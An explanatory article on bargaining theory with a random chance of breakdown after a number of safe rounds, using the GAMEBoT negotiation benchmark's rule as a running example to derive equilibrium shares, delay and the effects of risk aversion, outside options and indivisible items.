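# Bargaining under a random chance of ending after a fixed number of rounds

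## The rule, and the last-round problem it addresses

In game theory, bargaining is the problem of two players who can share something valuable only if they agree on how to divide it. Economists usually study it through alternating offers, in which one player proposes a division, the other accepts or rejects it, and whoever rejects an offer makes the next one. Every such procedure needs a rule for what happens if nobody ever accepts. The simplest is a fixed last round. Another is a random end, in which each rejection carries a set probability that talks stop and both players get nothing. Researchers who test how well AI systems negotiate have also used a mixture, with a number of guaranteed rounds before the random chance of ending begins.

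### The rule in GAMEBoT

The running example of that mixture comes from *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that sets large language models (the programs behind chatbots) against one another in eight games. One of the games, "Negotiation v2", adapts a bargaining game that Mike Lewis and colleagues published in 2017. Two players divide a pool containing several units of each of three kinds of item. Each player has a private value for a unit of each kind, and the whole pool is always worth 30 points to each player. The players take turns either accepting the other's latest proposal, which ends the game, or proposing a new division.

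The players' instructions state that after eight rounds without a deal, each further round has a "20 percent chance of ending". If the game ends before the players agree, both score 0.

In one match that Lin and colleagues print, the pool held two units of the first kind, two of the second and five of the third. Player 1 valued them at 9, 1 and 2 points a unit, and player 2 at 10, 5 and 0. Player 1 opened with a demand worth 24 points to player 1, which left player 2 items worth 10. Player 2 answered with a demand worth all 30 points, which left player 1 items worth 8. In round 3 player 1 made a concession by asking for only 16. A concession means lowering one's own demand or accepting an offer below it. By round 5 player 1's demand had risen to 23. The rules allow this, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) also assume in their survey of the theory, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*,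 that past offers do not bind the player who made them.

Because the two players value the items differently, a good division can beat an even split for both. In this match, each could have taken one unit of the first kind, with the second kind going to player 2 and the third to player 1, for 19 and 20 points. The basic theory ignores this and treats the total value to be divided as a single surplus equal to 1. A player's share is then a number between 0 and 1, and whatever one player gains the other loses. This simplification is harmless for studying the effect of an ending rule, but it would be a poor guide to how the models should trade items.

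A round is one offer by one player, the proposer, and the answer of the other, the responder. Player 1 proposes in odd rounds and player 2 in even ones. In the opening rounds, called safe rounds, another round always follows a rejection. In the risky rounds after them, a rejection ends the negotiation with probability p, the chance of ending, and leads to another round with probability q = 1 − p, the continuation probability. The failure payoff is what each player gets if the negotiation ends without a deal. In the running example there are 8 safe rounds, p is 0.2, q is 0.8 and the failure payoff is zero.

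The cleaned-up version of the rule does not match GAMEBoT exactly. There, a rejection in rounds 1 to 8 is safe, and a rejection in round 9 or later ends talks with probability 0.2. Lin and colleagues instead count each move as a round, so a player answers the seventh offer and makes the eighth within the same "round 8". They also do not specify whether the first draw comes before or after the ninth move. Depending on how the program handles this, the first rejection that could end talks may come a round or two earlier than in the cleaned-up version. This matters mainly because it can change which player makes the first risky offer, which is player 1 in the cleaned-up version.

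### One round: the ultimatum game

The case for a random end starts with the shortest negotiation, the ultimatum game. Player 1 proposes a division of the surplus. Player 2 either accepts, and they divide it that way, or rejects, and both get zero.

Suppose both players care only about their own share and both know it. The responder does better to accept any positive offer, since rejecting yields nothing. The proposer can foresee this and offer next to nothing. Osborne (2018) states in the lecture slides *Microeconomic Theory II* that if the players can divide the surplus as finely as they like, there is exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the proposer demands everything and the responder accepts every offer, even zero.

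In equilibrium, the responder accepts even an offer of zero, despite having no reason to prefer accepting it to rejecting it. If the responder accepted every positive offer but rejected zero, the proposer would want to make the smallest positive offer. No such offer exists when points can be divided indefinitely, since the proposer could always offer less, such as 0.001 instead of 0.01. The proposer would have no best offer, so this can't be an equilibrium. If the players can only divide whole points, there is also a second equilibrium in which the proposer offers one point, but the outcome is nearly the same.

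A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches. If the responder vows to reject anything below 0.6, and the proposer believes this and offers 0.6, neither gains by departing from that plan alone. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium, the weaker and more familiar notion. But the vow is not credible, because if the proposer did offer 0.3, the responder would lose 0.3 by rejecting it. Subgame perfection, an idea due to Reinhard Selten, rules out equilibria that rest on such threats. Binmore and colleagues illustrate the point with the familiar "final offer", which an opponent can dismiss as bombast unless the player who makes it would really be better off walking away.

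In the ultimatum game the offer is final because the rules make it so. The proposer needs no reputation for stubbornness.

### A known last round

In the slides, Osborne next asks whether the result is lopsided because player 2 has no chance to reply. The next version of the game therefore lets player 2 make a counter-offer after a rejection, and ends there.

Backward induction solves this game by working from the last decision to the first. If talks reach round 2, player 2 is the proposer in an ultimatum game and takes the whole surplus. Player 2 knows this in round 1 and will reject any smaller offer, so player 1 gets nothing whatever they propose. Adding a second round moves the entire advantage from player 1 to player 2 and leaves the split as lopsided as before. *Game-theoretic models of bargaining* (Roumanias, 2024) describes player 2 as now holding all the power of the ultimatum game.

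Equilibrium determines the division here but not the date of the deal. Because waiting does not reduce either player's payoff, Player 2 can, in equilibrium, either accept an offer of everything in round 1 or reject it and collect everything in round 2.

The same argument applies with 10 rounds. Player 2 proposes in round 10 and takes everything. In round 9 player 1 proposes, but player 2 will reject anything less than the whole because they can get the whole in round 10. In round 8 player 2 proposes, and player 1 will accept an offer of nothing because they can expect nothing from rounds 9 and 10. This reasoning extends back to the opening offer, so player 2 gets everything. With 11 rounds, player 1 would get everything instead. The outcome depends only on whether the number of rounds is odd or even, because that determines who proposes last.

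According to Binmore and colleagues, the Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl was the first to study alternating offers this way. His *Bargaining Theory* appeared in Stockholm in 1972. Its contents, as listed in the Danish economics journal Nationaløkonomisk Tidsskrift (1974), include a worked problem on how many shares a company should give for each share of another in a merger.

Ståhl's game is less extreme when players care about time. Time discounting means valuing a later deal less because it is later, which is different from fearing that the deal will fall through. In the standard form, each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a factor δ below 1. University of Waterloo's *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)* sets out the induction for an odd number of rounds T. The last proposer would take the whole surplus in round T. One round earlier, the other player need offer only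 δ, because δ now is worth as much as 1 a round later, and can keep 1 − δ. One round earlier still, the proposer must hand over δ(1 − δ). Carried back to the start, this leaves player 1 with

1 − δ + δ² − … + δ^(T−1)

which simplifies to (1 + δ^T)/(1 + δ). The same steps for an even T produce (1 − δ^T)/(1 + δ). With discounting, the players also agree in round 1, since delay would waste part of the surplus.

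| Last round | Who proposes in it | Player 1's share, no discounting | Player 1's share, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | Player 2 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 11 | Player 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

Impatience reduces the swing in player 1's share, but slowly. Even when players lose 10% per round, adding an eleventh round to a ten-round game doubles player 1's share. Waiting does not in itself reduce payoffs in GAMEBoT, so the undiscounted column applies. If Lin and colleagues had ended their game after exactly 8 rounds, player 2 would have made the last offer and, in theory, taken everything.

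### What the last-round argument needs

The argument requires that bargaining end and that both players know which round is last and who will propose in it.

*Ståhl's bargaining model* covers a version in which a fair coin, not a fixed order, picks the proposer in every round up to a known last one. Neither player knows in advance who will make the final offer, so before the last toss each expects half the surplus. In the second-to-last round, the responder will therefore not accept less than half, and the proposer offers half and keeps the rest. Without discounting, any game of two or more rounds ends in an even split.

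The other requirement is that both players know when the end is near, because a final offer works as an ultimatum only if the other side knows it is final. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), one player makes every offer, there are only two possible agreements, and both players get zero if time runs out. With perfect memory, the players agree at once. If the responder is absent-minded and may not realise that the deadline is near, backward induction fails because the responder may not accept in the final period.

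### Why designers make the end random

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*. They trained software agents to divide a pool of items and at first gave them a fixed limit of 10 turns. The agent that moved first had an advantage, because it could stall and then make a lopsided offer that the other agent had to accept or get nothing.

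This is consistent with the odd-and-even rule if we count only offers that can receive an answer. Player 2 may make a proposal on turn 10, but there is no turn 11 on which to accept it. The last offer that can be accepted is the one player 1 makes on turn 9, so the ten turns contain nine rounds, an odd number, which favours player 1 rather than player 2.

Cao and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a random one, drawn for each game between 4 and 10 turns from a truncated Poisson distribution with mean 7. Players don't know in advance when the game will end, but they know it can't go past turn 10. If the truncation simply cuts off values outside the range of a Poisson distribution with parameter 7, a game that reaches turn 4 has an 11% chance of ending there, rising to 33% at turn 7, 59% at turn 9 and 100% at turn 10. Two agents who reach turn 9 therefore still know that player 1 holds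 the last offer that can be answered. The old advantage remains in that case, but only about 9% of games have a tenth turn.

When the chance of ending is constant, a rejection is followed by another round with probability q, however long the talks have lasted. There is no round that both players know to be the last, so backward induction has no starting point. Neither player can hold out knowing that a final demand that cannot be countered is coming.

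The random end is also meant to put players who refuse an offer at risk of losing the deal. Binmore and colleagues quote the economist John Cross, who remarked that bargainers who didn't care when they reached a deal would have no reason to care whether they reached one. If players lost nothing by waiting and there were no last round, neither would have a reason to settle. The risk of losing the deal gives even perfectly patient players a reason. With p at 0.2, a player who turns down an offer in a risky round, expecting a deal worth 15 points in the next, loses an average of 3 of those points by waiting.

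Lin and colleagues mention only this second purpose. They write that the change gives players an incentive to weigh both their own gain and "collaborative outcomes", and they do not bring up last-round ultimatums. In their instructions, they also advise the models to ask aggressively in the early rounds and to consider being more cooperative later, for example beyond round 8, so as not to end with nothing. They assume, without deriving it, that a sensible bargainer would respond to safe and risky rounds in this way.

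### How long talks last at a 20% chance of ending

If the players reject every offer, talks are certain to reach round 9, the first round in which a rejection can end them. Talks continue past one such rejection with probability 0.8, past two with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and past k with probability 0.8^k.

| Rejections in risky rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
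| Chance that talks are still open | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Talks are still slightly more likely to be open than closed after three rejections, but not after four. The average number of risky rounds is the sum of the chances that each one takes place: 1 for round 9, 0.8 for round 10, 0.64 for round 11, and so on without end. This sum is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 1/p, which is 5. Two players who never agree will therefore play 13 rounds on average, 8 safe and 5 risky.

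The number of risky rounds varies widely around its average. The most likely number is one, with probability 0.2, but about one in nine pairs that never agree will still be bargaining after ten rejections in risky rounds. A pair that reaches round 20 can expect 5 more risky rounds, counting the current one, just as it could in round 9. The expected end therefore doesn't get closer as a known deadline would, which should matter for the deadline effect, the bunching of agreements just before a deadline.

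### Three rules that are easy to confuse

"Random ending" can describe different games, and results about one do not carry over to another without an argument. The table compares a game with a known last round, a game that has a chance of ending from the first round, and a game with safe rounds followed by risky ones. The chance of ending is 0.2 in every risky round, and the last two columns apply if the players reject every offer.

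| Rule | Risk after a rejection in round 1 | Risk after a rejection in round 9 | Chance of reaching round 10 | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known last round, the 10th | None | None | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of ending from round 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.13 | 5 |
| 8 safe rounds, then risky ones | None | 20% | 0.80 | 13 |

When the last round is known, both players can reason backward from it, and the last proposer benefits. When talks can end at random from the first round, every round is the same except for who proposes, and in equilibrium the first proposer has only a modest advantage. GAMEBoT's rule combines features of both. The first eight rejections carry no risk of ending the talks, as before a known deadline, but they are followed by an open-ended series of rounds in which a rejection may end them, not by an ultimatum.

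Cao and colleagues' version fits none of the three rows because its first three turns are safe, the risk then rises, and turn 10 is the last. GAMEBoT's 20% is not the chance that a whole negotiation fails, because that chance ranges from zero for a pair that agrees by round 8 to 100% for a pair that never agrees.

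## A constant chance of losing the deal

Suppose talks have reached the risky rounds of the running example, where every rejection carries the same 20% chance that both players get nothing. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky analysed this kind of bargaining in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986). They compared two reasons to settle: impatience, which Rubinstein had studied in 1982, and the risk that negotiations break down. When only the risk matters, there is exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the first proposer gets slightly more than half if the chance of ending is 20%.

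### The equilibrium shares

Every risky round looks the same to its proposer, so we can look for an equilibrium in which every proposer asks for the same share, x, and the responder accepts.

A responder who rejects becomes the next proposer with probability q, and then gets x. Otherwise the responder gets nothing, so rejecting is worth qx on average. The proposer has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more. The two shares add up to the whole surplus:

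x + qx = 1, so x = 1/(1 + q)

When q is 0.8, the proposer keeps 5/9 and the responder gets 4/9, or 16.7 and 13.3 of GAMEBoT's 30 points. The responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, since rejecting gives an 80% chance of 16.7 points, which is worth 13.3.

The proposer can't do better by asking for more. If player 1 asks for 20 points, player 2 rejects. With probability 0.8, player 2 then gets to propose and offers player 1 the responder's share of 13.3 points, so player 1 earns 10.7 points on average instead of 16.7.

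The players therefore agree at once, so they never face the 20% chance of ending. That chance affects the division only by changing what they could expect after a rejection.

| Chance of ending, p | Proposer's share | Responder's share | Out of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.497 | 15.1 and 14.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 16.7 and 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 20 and 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 and 0 |

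When p is 1, the first rejection ends the bargaining, so the game is an ultimatum game. As p falls, the proposer's advantage and the reason to settle both shrink towards zero. At p = 0.01, a player who expects 15 points loses only 0.15 of a point on average by rejecting. A designer who wants both a fair division and strong pressure to agree therefore has to compromise between them.

The responder values a deal one round later at q times its worth, just as an impatient player values it at δ times its worth. The formula for Ståhl's game with a known last round therefore applies, with 0.8 in place of δ. If risky bargaining had to stop after 10 rounds, player 1 would get 0.50, and after 11 rounds 0.60. With a limit of 30 rounds, player 1 would get 0.555, within a tenth of a percentage point of 5/9. Any program that runs such a game will probably have a maximum number of rounds, but a distant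 limit seems to have little effect on the split.

Players can be impatient to different degrees, whereas a random chance of ending is the same for both, so neither has the advantage of being more patient. For players who differ in patience, Osborne's (2018) lecture slides, *ECO2030*, give player 1's share as (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If player 1 loses 10% of a deal's value per round (δ₁ = 0.9) and player 2 loses 20% (δ₂ = 0.8), player 1 gets 0.71. The same advantage could arise with a random ending if player 1 thought the chance was 10%, player 2 thought it was 20%, and each knew the other's opinion. Player 1 would again get 0.71. GAMEBoT's instructions give both players the same chance of ending.

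### Why there is no other equilibrium

The derivation above assumed that every proposer makes the same demand. Osborne's slides state that there are no other equilibria, including ones in which players punish each other for past demands. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof for impatient players, which Binmore and colleagues reproduce in their 1989 survey. The same proof works for a chance of ending.

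Let M be the most a proposer could get in any equilibrium, and m the least. A responder who rejects gets at most M as the next proposer, so rejecting is worth at most qM. The responder will accept any offer above qM, so the proposer can get as close to 1 − qM as they like. So m is at least 1 − qM. Rejecting is also worth at least qm to the responder, so M is at most 1 − qm.

These two limits force M and m to be equal. M is at most 1, so when q is 0.8, m is at least 0.2. Then M is at most 0.84, so m is at least 0.328, which puts M at 0.738 or less. Each step cuts the gap between the bounds by a fifth, so M and m must both equal 5/9.

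If q were 1, the gap would never shrink. Without risk or impatience, every division of the surplus is an equilibrium, because a player who holds out for a given share loses nothing by waiting. Even a small chance of ending rules out all but one of these divisions, provided the players can divide the surplus finely.

The proof allows for strategies that depend on everything that has happened so far, but in equilibrium a player's past demands don't lead the other player to concede. Suppose player 1 has asked for 20 points in each of the last four risky rounds in which player 1 proposed. Player 2 still expects 16.7 points as the next proposer and still rejects anything below 13.3. Binmore and colleagues point out that assuming this behaviour would be hard to justify, because it amounts to assuming that players learn nothing from each other's past demands. Here it follows from the proof, which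 relies on both players knowing exactly what the other wants and trusting the other to reason correctly. A record of stubbornness can matter if either condition fails.

The result also requires exactly two players. The survey includes an example by Shaked in which three players take turns proposing and all must agree. If a deal's value to each player falls by no more than half from one round to the next, any division can be an equilibrium. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) presents the formal theory in detail, with full proofs.

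### The price of holding out

A player can still use the equilibrium reasoning against an opponent who does not follow the equilibrium. Suppose the player has an offer worth z and expects V on average if talks continue. Rejecting is worth qV, so the player should reject only if V is more than z/q.

At p = 0.2, z/q is 1.25z, so the player should turn down an offer only if they expect at least 25% more from continuing. A player offered 12 points should turn them down only if they expect more than 15. At p = 0.01 the required improvement is about 1%, and at p = 0.5 it is 100%.

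The more risky rejections it takes to get a better deal, the better that deal must be to justify turning down the current offer. A player who expects to get it after two risky rejections needs 56% more than the current offer, and one who plans to wear the opponent down over three needs 95% more.

A rejection has the same chance of ending the talks for both players, so the player who expects more from the next round loses more on average. If that chance is 20%, and player 1 expects 20 points from the next round and player 2 expects 10, player 1 loses an average of 4 points from a rejection and player 2 loses 2. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) builds a model around this idea. Each player chooses a level of toughness instead of exchanging offers, and being tougher brings a larger share but makes talks more likely to fail.

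In Rasmusen's first example, player 1's share is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two players' levels of toughness, and talks fail with probability (x₁ + x₂)/12. If player 1 chooses 4 and player 2 chooses 2, player 1's share is two-thirds of the surplus and player 2's is one-third. A small increase in toughness by either player raises the chance of failure by the same amount, but player 1 would lose twice as much if talks failed. So player 1 gains by being less tough, and player 2 gains by being tougher. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 3, which gives an even split if talks succeed but makes them fail half the time. Rasmusen shows that other ways of linking toughness to failure can make the chance of failure as small as one likes while keeping the even split.

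Under GAMEBoT's rule, by contrast, the chance of ending is 20% however generous the rejected offer was. Rasmusen notes that in Rubinstein's game a proposer loses nothing by asking for a little more, up to the point at which the other player would reject. The same is true in GAMEBoT. Player 1 can raise a demand from 15 points to 16.7 at no risk, but at 16.8 player 2 rejects. The proposer gets more than half because the rule has no penalty for demanding the most the other player will accept.

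### Players who dislike risk

So far both players have cared only about their average payoff. A risk-averse player would rather have a sure 10 points than a coin toss between 20 and nothing. Economists describe this with a utility function u, which rises more slowly as the payoff gets larger, and assume that players maximise their average utility.

The equilibrium works in the same way as before. Let a be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and b player 1's share when player 2 proposes. Each responder must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If failure is worth zero to both, this gives the two conditions in Osborne's slides:

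u₁(b) = q u₁(a)

u₂(1 − a) = q u₂(1 − b)

Suppose player 1's utility is the square root of their share, and player 2 is risk-neutral. The first condition becomes √b = 0.8√a, so b = 0.64a. The second becomes 1 − a = 0.8(1 − b). Substituting for b gives 1 − a = 0.8 − 0.512a, so a is about 0.41 and b is about 0.26.

| | Player 1 (risk-averse) | Player 2 (risk-neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 proposes | 12.3 points | 17.7 points |
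| Player 2 proposes | 7.9 points | 22.1 points |

Player 1 gets less than player 2 even when player 1 proposes, because player 1 is more averse to the risk of losing the deal. Player 1 values an 80% chance of some payoff the same as 64% of that payoff for certain. To make up for the risk of rejecting an offer, player 1 therefore needs a share 56% larger in the next round, while a risk-neutral player needs one only 25% larger. Player 2 can exploit this. If both players had square-root utility, they would bargain as if the chance of ending were 36% instead of 20%, and the first proposer would get 0.61.

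For any q, player 1's share as proposer in this example is 1/(1 + q + q²). As p falls towards zero, this share falls towards 1/3, and player 1's share as responder rises towards the same value. This limiting division is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. Nash set out conditions that a reasonable division should satisfy, without specifying a bargaining procedure, and showed that only one division satisfies them. That division maximises the product of the players' gains in utility over what they would get without a deal. Here the product is √x · (1 − x), where x is player 1's share, and it is largest at x = 1/3.

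The indifference conditions explain why the two agree. They imply that if player 2 proposes instead of player 1, player 1's utility is multiplied by 0.8 and player 2's is divided by 0.8, so the product of their utilities stays the same. In the example, the product is 0.378 at both divisions, and the division with the highest possible product, 0.385, lies between them. As p gets smaller, the two divisions move closer to each other and to the one with the highest product.

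Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky found that the model with impatience also approaches the Nash solution, but that the utilities have to reflect the players' attitudes to risk when the chance of ending pushes them to agree, and their attitudes to delay when impatience does.

Risk aversion is less clearly a weakness in bargaining generally. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, points out that it makes no difference in Rubinstein's model with impatience, as long as the player's preferences between riskless outcomes stay the same. Osborne then studies a game in which both players begin by demanding the same share, more than half, and can only wait or give in. More risk-averse players give in sooner. A player does better when potential opponents are more risk-averse if both players come from a single population, but worse if they come from two separate populations.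 In the example with alternating offers and a random end, however, the risk-averse player clearly loses out.

### Failure payoffs and outside options

Suppose that the failure payoffs are not zero, but d₁ for player 1 and d₂ for player 2, and that these add up to less than the surplus. For risk-neutral players, Osborne's slides give the share that player 1 keeps as proposer, which in the notation used here is

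(1 − d₂ + q d₁)/(1 + q)

This equals d₁ + (1 − d₁ − d₂)/(1 + q). Each player first gets their failure payoff, and then they divide the rest in the usual proportions, 5/9 to 4/9 at p = 0.2. As p falls towards zero, the division of the rest approaches an equal split.

If player 1 would get 6 points on failure and player 2 nothing, player 1's share as first proposer rises from 16.7 points to 19.3. If player 2 would get the 6 points instead, player 1's share falls to 13.3. The players still agree immediately, so neither collects the 6 points, but having them to fall back on makes rejecting an offer less risky. To justify rejecting an offer of 12, a player with this fallback needs to expect only 13.5 points from continuing, instead of 15.

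An outside option is something a player can take instead of continuing to bargain, such as another buyer's bid. Its effect is quite different from that of a failure payoff. Osborne's slides show that when players are impatient, an outside option changes the outcome only if it is worth more than the player would have got without it. The same holds when talks have a chance of ending, provided the option disappears if they end. The table shows what player 2 gets if player 1 makes the first offer and p is 0.2.

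| Value to player 2 | Player 2's points if it is a failure payoff | Player 2's points if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| 15 | 21.7 | 15.0 |
| 18 | 23.3 | 18.0 |

If player 2 can get 13.3 points by staying, player 1 has no reason to believe a threat to leave for 12. If leaving would give player 2 15 points, the threat is credible, and player 1 offers exactly enough to stop player 2 from leaving. A failure payoff can affect player 1's offer without any threat, because bargaining may end by chance whether player 2 wants it to or not.

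The result for outside options depends on when a player can leave. In the version above, player 2 can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so player 1 has a last chance to keep player 2 from leaving. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues describe another version, also by Shaked, in which a player can leave after the opponent refuses an offer. The player can then present an offer as final. The opponent believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so the outcome is no longer unique.

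GAMEBoT has no outside option. Letting models leave the talks for a few points would probably change little in theory, but giving them the same points when talks ended by chance would change every offer.

### Surpluses that come in large units

The uniqueness proof assumes that players can divide the surplus as finely as they like. Binmore and colleagues give the example of a dollar that players can divide only into whole cents. If a round's delay reduces a deal's value by less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium.

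Suppose 30 points can be divided only into whole points and p is 0.01. Both players always propose 25 for player 1 and 5 for player 2, and both reject anything less. If player 2 offers player 1 24, rejecting is worth 0.99 × 25 = 24.75, so player 1 rejects. If player 1 offers player 2 4, rejecting is worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so player 2 rejects too. Accepting a lower offer means losing at least one point, while rejecting it loses less than one point on average. The same reasoning supports every whole-point division as long as p is at most 1/30.

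*Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit* (1990) contains the general result for impatient players. Any division is possible if offers follow each other quickly enough, but if the loss from each delay is fixed, all the equilibria converge to Rubinstein's as the smallest unit shrinks. At p = 0.2, whole points are already small enough to keep the equilibria fairly close to Rubinstein's. Repeating the squeeze argument on M and m with whole points shows that the first proposer must get between 15 and 18 points.

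GAMEBoT's items are much larger units than that. In the match that Lin and colleagues print, one item of the first kind is worth 9 points to player 1 and 10 to player 2. Players in GAMEBoT don't know each other's values, but if they did and had reached the risky rounds, there would be at least three equilibria at p = 0.2, each with immediate agreement.

| Equilibrium | Player 1's and player 2's points if player 1 proposes | If player 2 proposes |
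|---|---|---|
| They share the first kind | 19 and 20 | 19 and 20 |
| Player 1 gets both units of the first kind | 28 and 10 | 28 and 10 |
| Player 2 gets both units of the first kind | 11 and 25 | 10 and 30 |

In the second case, player 2 accepts 10 points because rejecting leads to the same division with probability 0.8, which is worth 8. As proposer, player 2 could do better only by keeping a unit of the first kind. That would leave player 1 with at most 21 points, which player 1 would reject because holding out for 28 is worth 22.4. Units can't be split, so player 2 has no better offer that player 1 would accept.

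The Nash solution favours the first equilibrium, where the product of the two payoffs is 380, against 300 or less in the others. Most people would also call it the fair one, but the random end doesn't select it. So the division into 16.7 and 13.3 points is better for showing how strongly a 20% chance of ending pushes players to agree than for predicting individual GAMEBoT matches, even between perfect reasoners.

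### If players can still accept the last offer

In all of these models, once talks stop, the responder can no longer accept the offer they just rejected. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *Reinterpreting the meaning of breakdown*, argues that this is often unrealistic. A negotiator who is fed up, or whose boss demands an immediate result, could still take the last offer if it is better than nothing. In Vidal-Puga's model, the random event therefore turns the current offer into an ultimatum. The responder gets one more chance to accept it, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses again.

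This small change reverses the prediction for patient players. A responder accepts almost any final offer, so a player whose offer becomes final does best by having demanded the whole surplus. Both players therefore demand the whole surplus every time and reject each other's demands until the random event makes one of them final.

With p at 0.2 and no impatience, the first proposer gets everything with probability 0.2 + 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + …, or 5/9. The average payoffs are still 16.7 and 13.3 points, but now one player gets all 30 and the other gets none.

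Impatience can restore agreement. Vidal-Puga derives the conditions on the chance of ending, p, and the discount factor, δ. At p = 0.2, the players agree immediately if a deal loses about 12% or more of its value with each round of delay. They hold out until the random event if it loses less than about 3%. In between, there are many equilibria, some with delay, and the proposer may do better by starting with an offer that the other player will reject. Vidal-Puga compares this to Spanish house sellers who set a high price and plan to lower it. When the players agree immediately, the proposer's share is 1/(1 + δ), which does not depend on the chance of ending.

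GAMEBoT uses the original version of breakdown. A designer could easily make it more lenient by letting the responder reconsider when the random draw ends the game. For patient players, the theory then predicts extreme demands in every risky round, whereas under the original rule it predicts a nearly even deal in the first risky round.

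## Safe rounds followed by risky rounds

Under GAMEBoT's rule, rejecting an offer carries no risk of ending the bargaining in the first eight rounds and a 20% risk in each round after that. If both players know each other's values, the division is the same as it would be if the risk started immediately. The safe rounds do affect when the players may agree and who is proposing when the risk begins.

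### Carrying the risky share back

In round 9, the first risky round, player 1 proposes and keeps 1/(1 + q), or 5/9 at q = 0.8. In round 8, player 2 proposes. Player 1 can reject at no risk and get 5/9 in round 9, so player 2 has to offer 5/9 and keeps 4/9. In round 7, player 1 proposes. Player 2 can get 4/9 by waiting, so player 1 offers 4/9 and keeps 5/9. The same two steps repeat back to round 1, where player 1 still gets 16.7 points and player 2 gets 13.3.

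A proposer has an advantage in a risky round because the responder will accept a little less rather than risk losing the deal. Safe rounds carry no such risk, so Player 2 gains nothing from making four of the eight safe offers.

The number of safe rounds therefore matters only because it determines who makes the first risky offer. With 8, 10 or 800 safe rounds, player 1 makes that offer and gets 5/9, while with 7 or 9, player 2 does. Adding one safe round moves 3.3 points from one player to the other, and adding a second moves them back.

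Lawsuits have a similar structure. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on negotiation, describes a plaintiff and a defendant who take turns proposing a settlement before a court date. Each pays a lawyer a small fee per day of talks and a much larger sum if the case goes to court. Suppose the court would award the plaintiff 100, a trial would cost each side 20, and the daily fee is 1. If the defendant makes the last offer, the plaintiff accepts 80, the award minus the cost of a trial. A day earlier, the plaintiff can ask for 81, because settling then saves the defendant a day's fee. The day before that, the defendant offers 80 again. The settlement is 80 or 81 whether there are 4 days of talks or 40. If the plaintiff makes the last offer instead, the settlement is 119 or 120.

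### Which round is the first risky one

Lin and colleagues don't say when the program makes its first random draw. If it draws after the ninth move, player 1's answer to the eighth offer, a rejection in round 8 can already end talks. In that case, player 2 makes the first risky offer and gets 16.7 points, and player 1 gets 13.3.

If the draw came just before the ninth move, the game might end before the eighth offer was answered. The risk would then start when player 2 rejects the seventh offer, and the advantage would return to player 1.

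The models' instructions don't specify which version they are playing. Suppose both players think round 8 and round 9 are equally likely to be the first round in which a rejection can end talks. A rejection in round 8 then has a 10% chance of ending them. Player 1 expects 5/9 in round 9, so player 2 has to offer 0.9 × 5/9, or exactly half. The offer is half for any p, because the chance that talks survive a rejection in round 8 is 1 − p/2, which is half of 1 + q.

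The ambiguity matters more to a player who dislikes risk. If player 1 has the square-root utility from the last section and player 2 is risk-neutral, player 1 gets 12.3 points when making the first risky offer and 7.9 when receiving it. These shares also carry back unchanged through the safe rounds, because nothing in those rounds is uncertain.

It probably has little effect on the benchmark's rankings. Lin and colleagues had every pair of models play 20 matches of each game, with each model going first in 10, so any advantage from going first or second should roughly cancel out. It would matter to anyone comparing the split in a single match with the theory.

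The instructions also push the models away from the predicted division. They advise a model to consider rejecting any offer worth less than 15 points to it and not to propose a division that would leave it with less than 15. If the models were dividing a fixed 30 points, two that followed this advice strictly could agree only on 15 each. The models in GAMEBoT can agree on other divisions because they value the items differently.

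### When the players agree

As in the two-round game without discounting, the theory predicts the division but not the date of agreement. If player 1 offers 13.3 points in round 1, player 2 can accept or reject, since rejecting leads to the same 13.3 points later. Player 1 also loses nothing by waiting, and so has no reason to improve the offer. In equilibrium, agreement can come in any round from 1 to 9. It can't come later, because a rejection in round 9 would put part of the surplus at risk, so player 1 does better to make an offer that player 2 accepts.

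The players' demands before they agree are equally undetermined. Osborne shows that in the two-round game, player 1 may open with any offer.

In one equilibrium, both players follow Lin and colleagues' advice to be aggressive early and more cooperative after round 8. Each demands all 30 points in every safe round and rejects the other's demands, and in round 9 player 1 proposes 16.7 points for itself and 13.3 for player 2. But the aggressive demands gain neither player anything, because in another equilibrium they agree on the same division in round 1.

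A small cost of delay settles the date. Suppose a deal is worth δ times as much after each round of waiting, in safe and risky rounds alike. The responder in a safe round now accepts δ times what they would get as the next proposer, so a proposer who delays wastes part of the surplus. The players agree in round 1. In the version where player 1 makes the first risky offer, player 1's share is

1/(1 + δ) + δ⁸ × [1/(1 + qδ) − 1/(1 + δ)]

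The first term is what player 1 would get if impatience were the only reason to settle. The second is the effect of the risk, which is multiplied by δ for each safe round before the first risky one. If the risk starts in round 8, when player 2 makes the offer, the second term is subtracted instead and δ⁸ becomes δ⁷.

| Value lost per round of delay | Player 1's share if the risk starts in round 9 | Player 1's share if it starts in round 8 |
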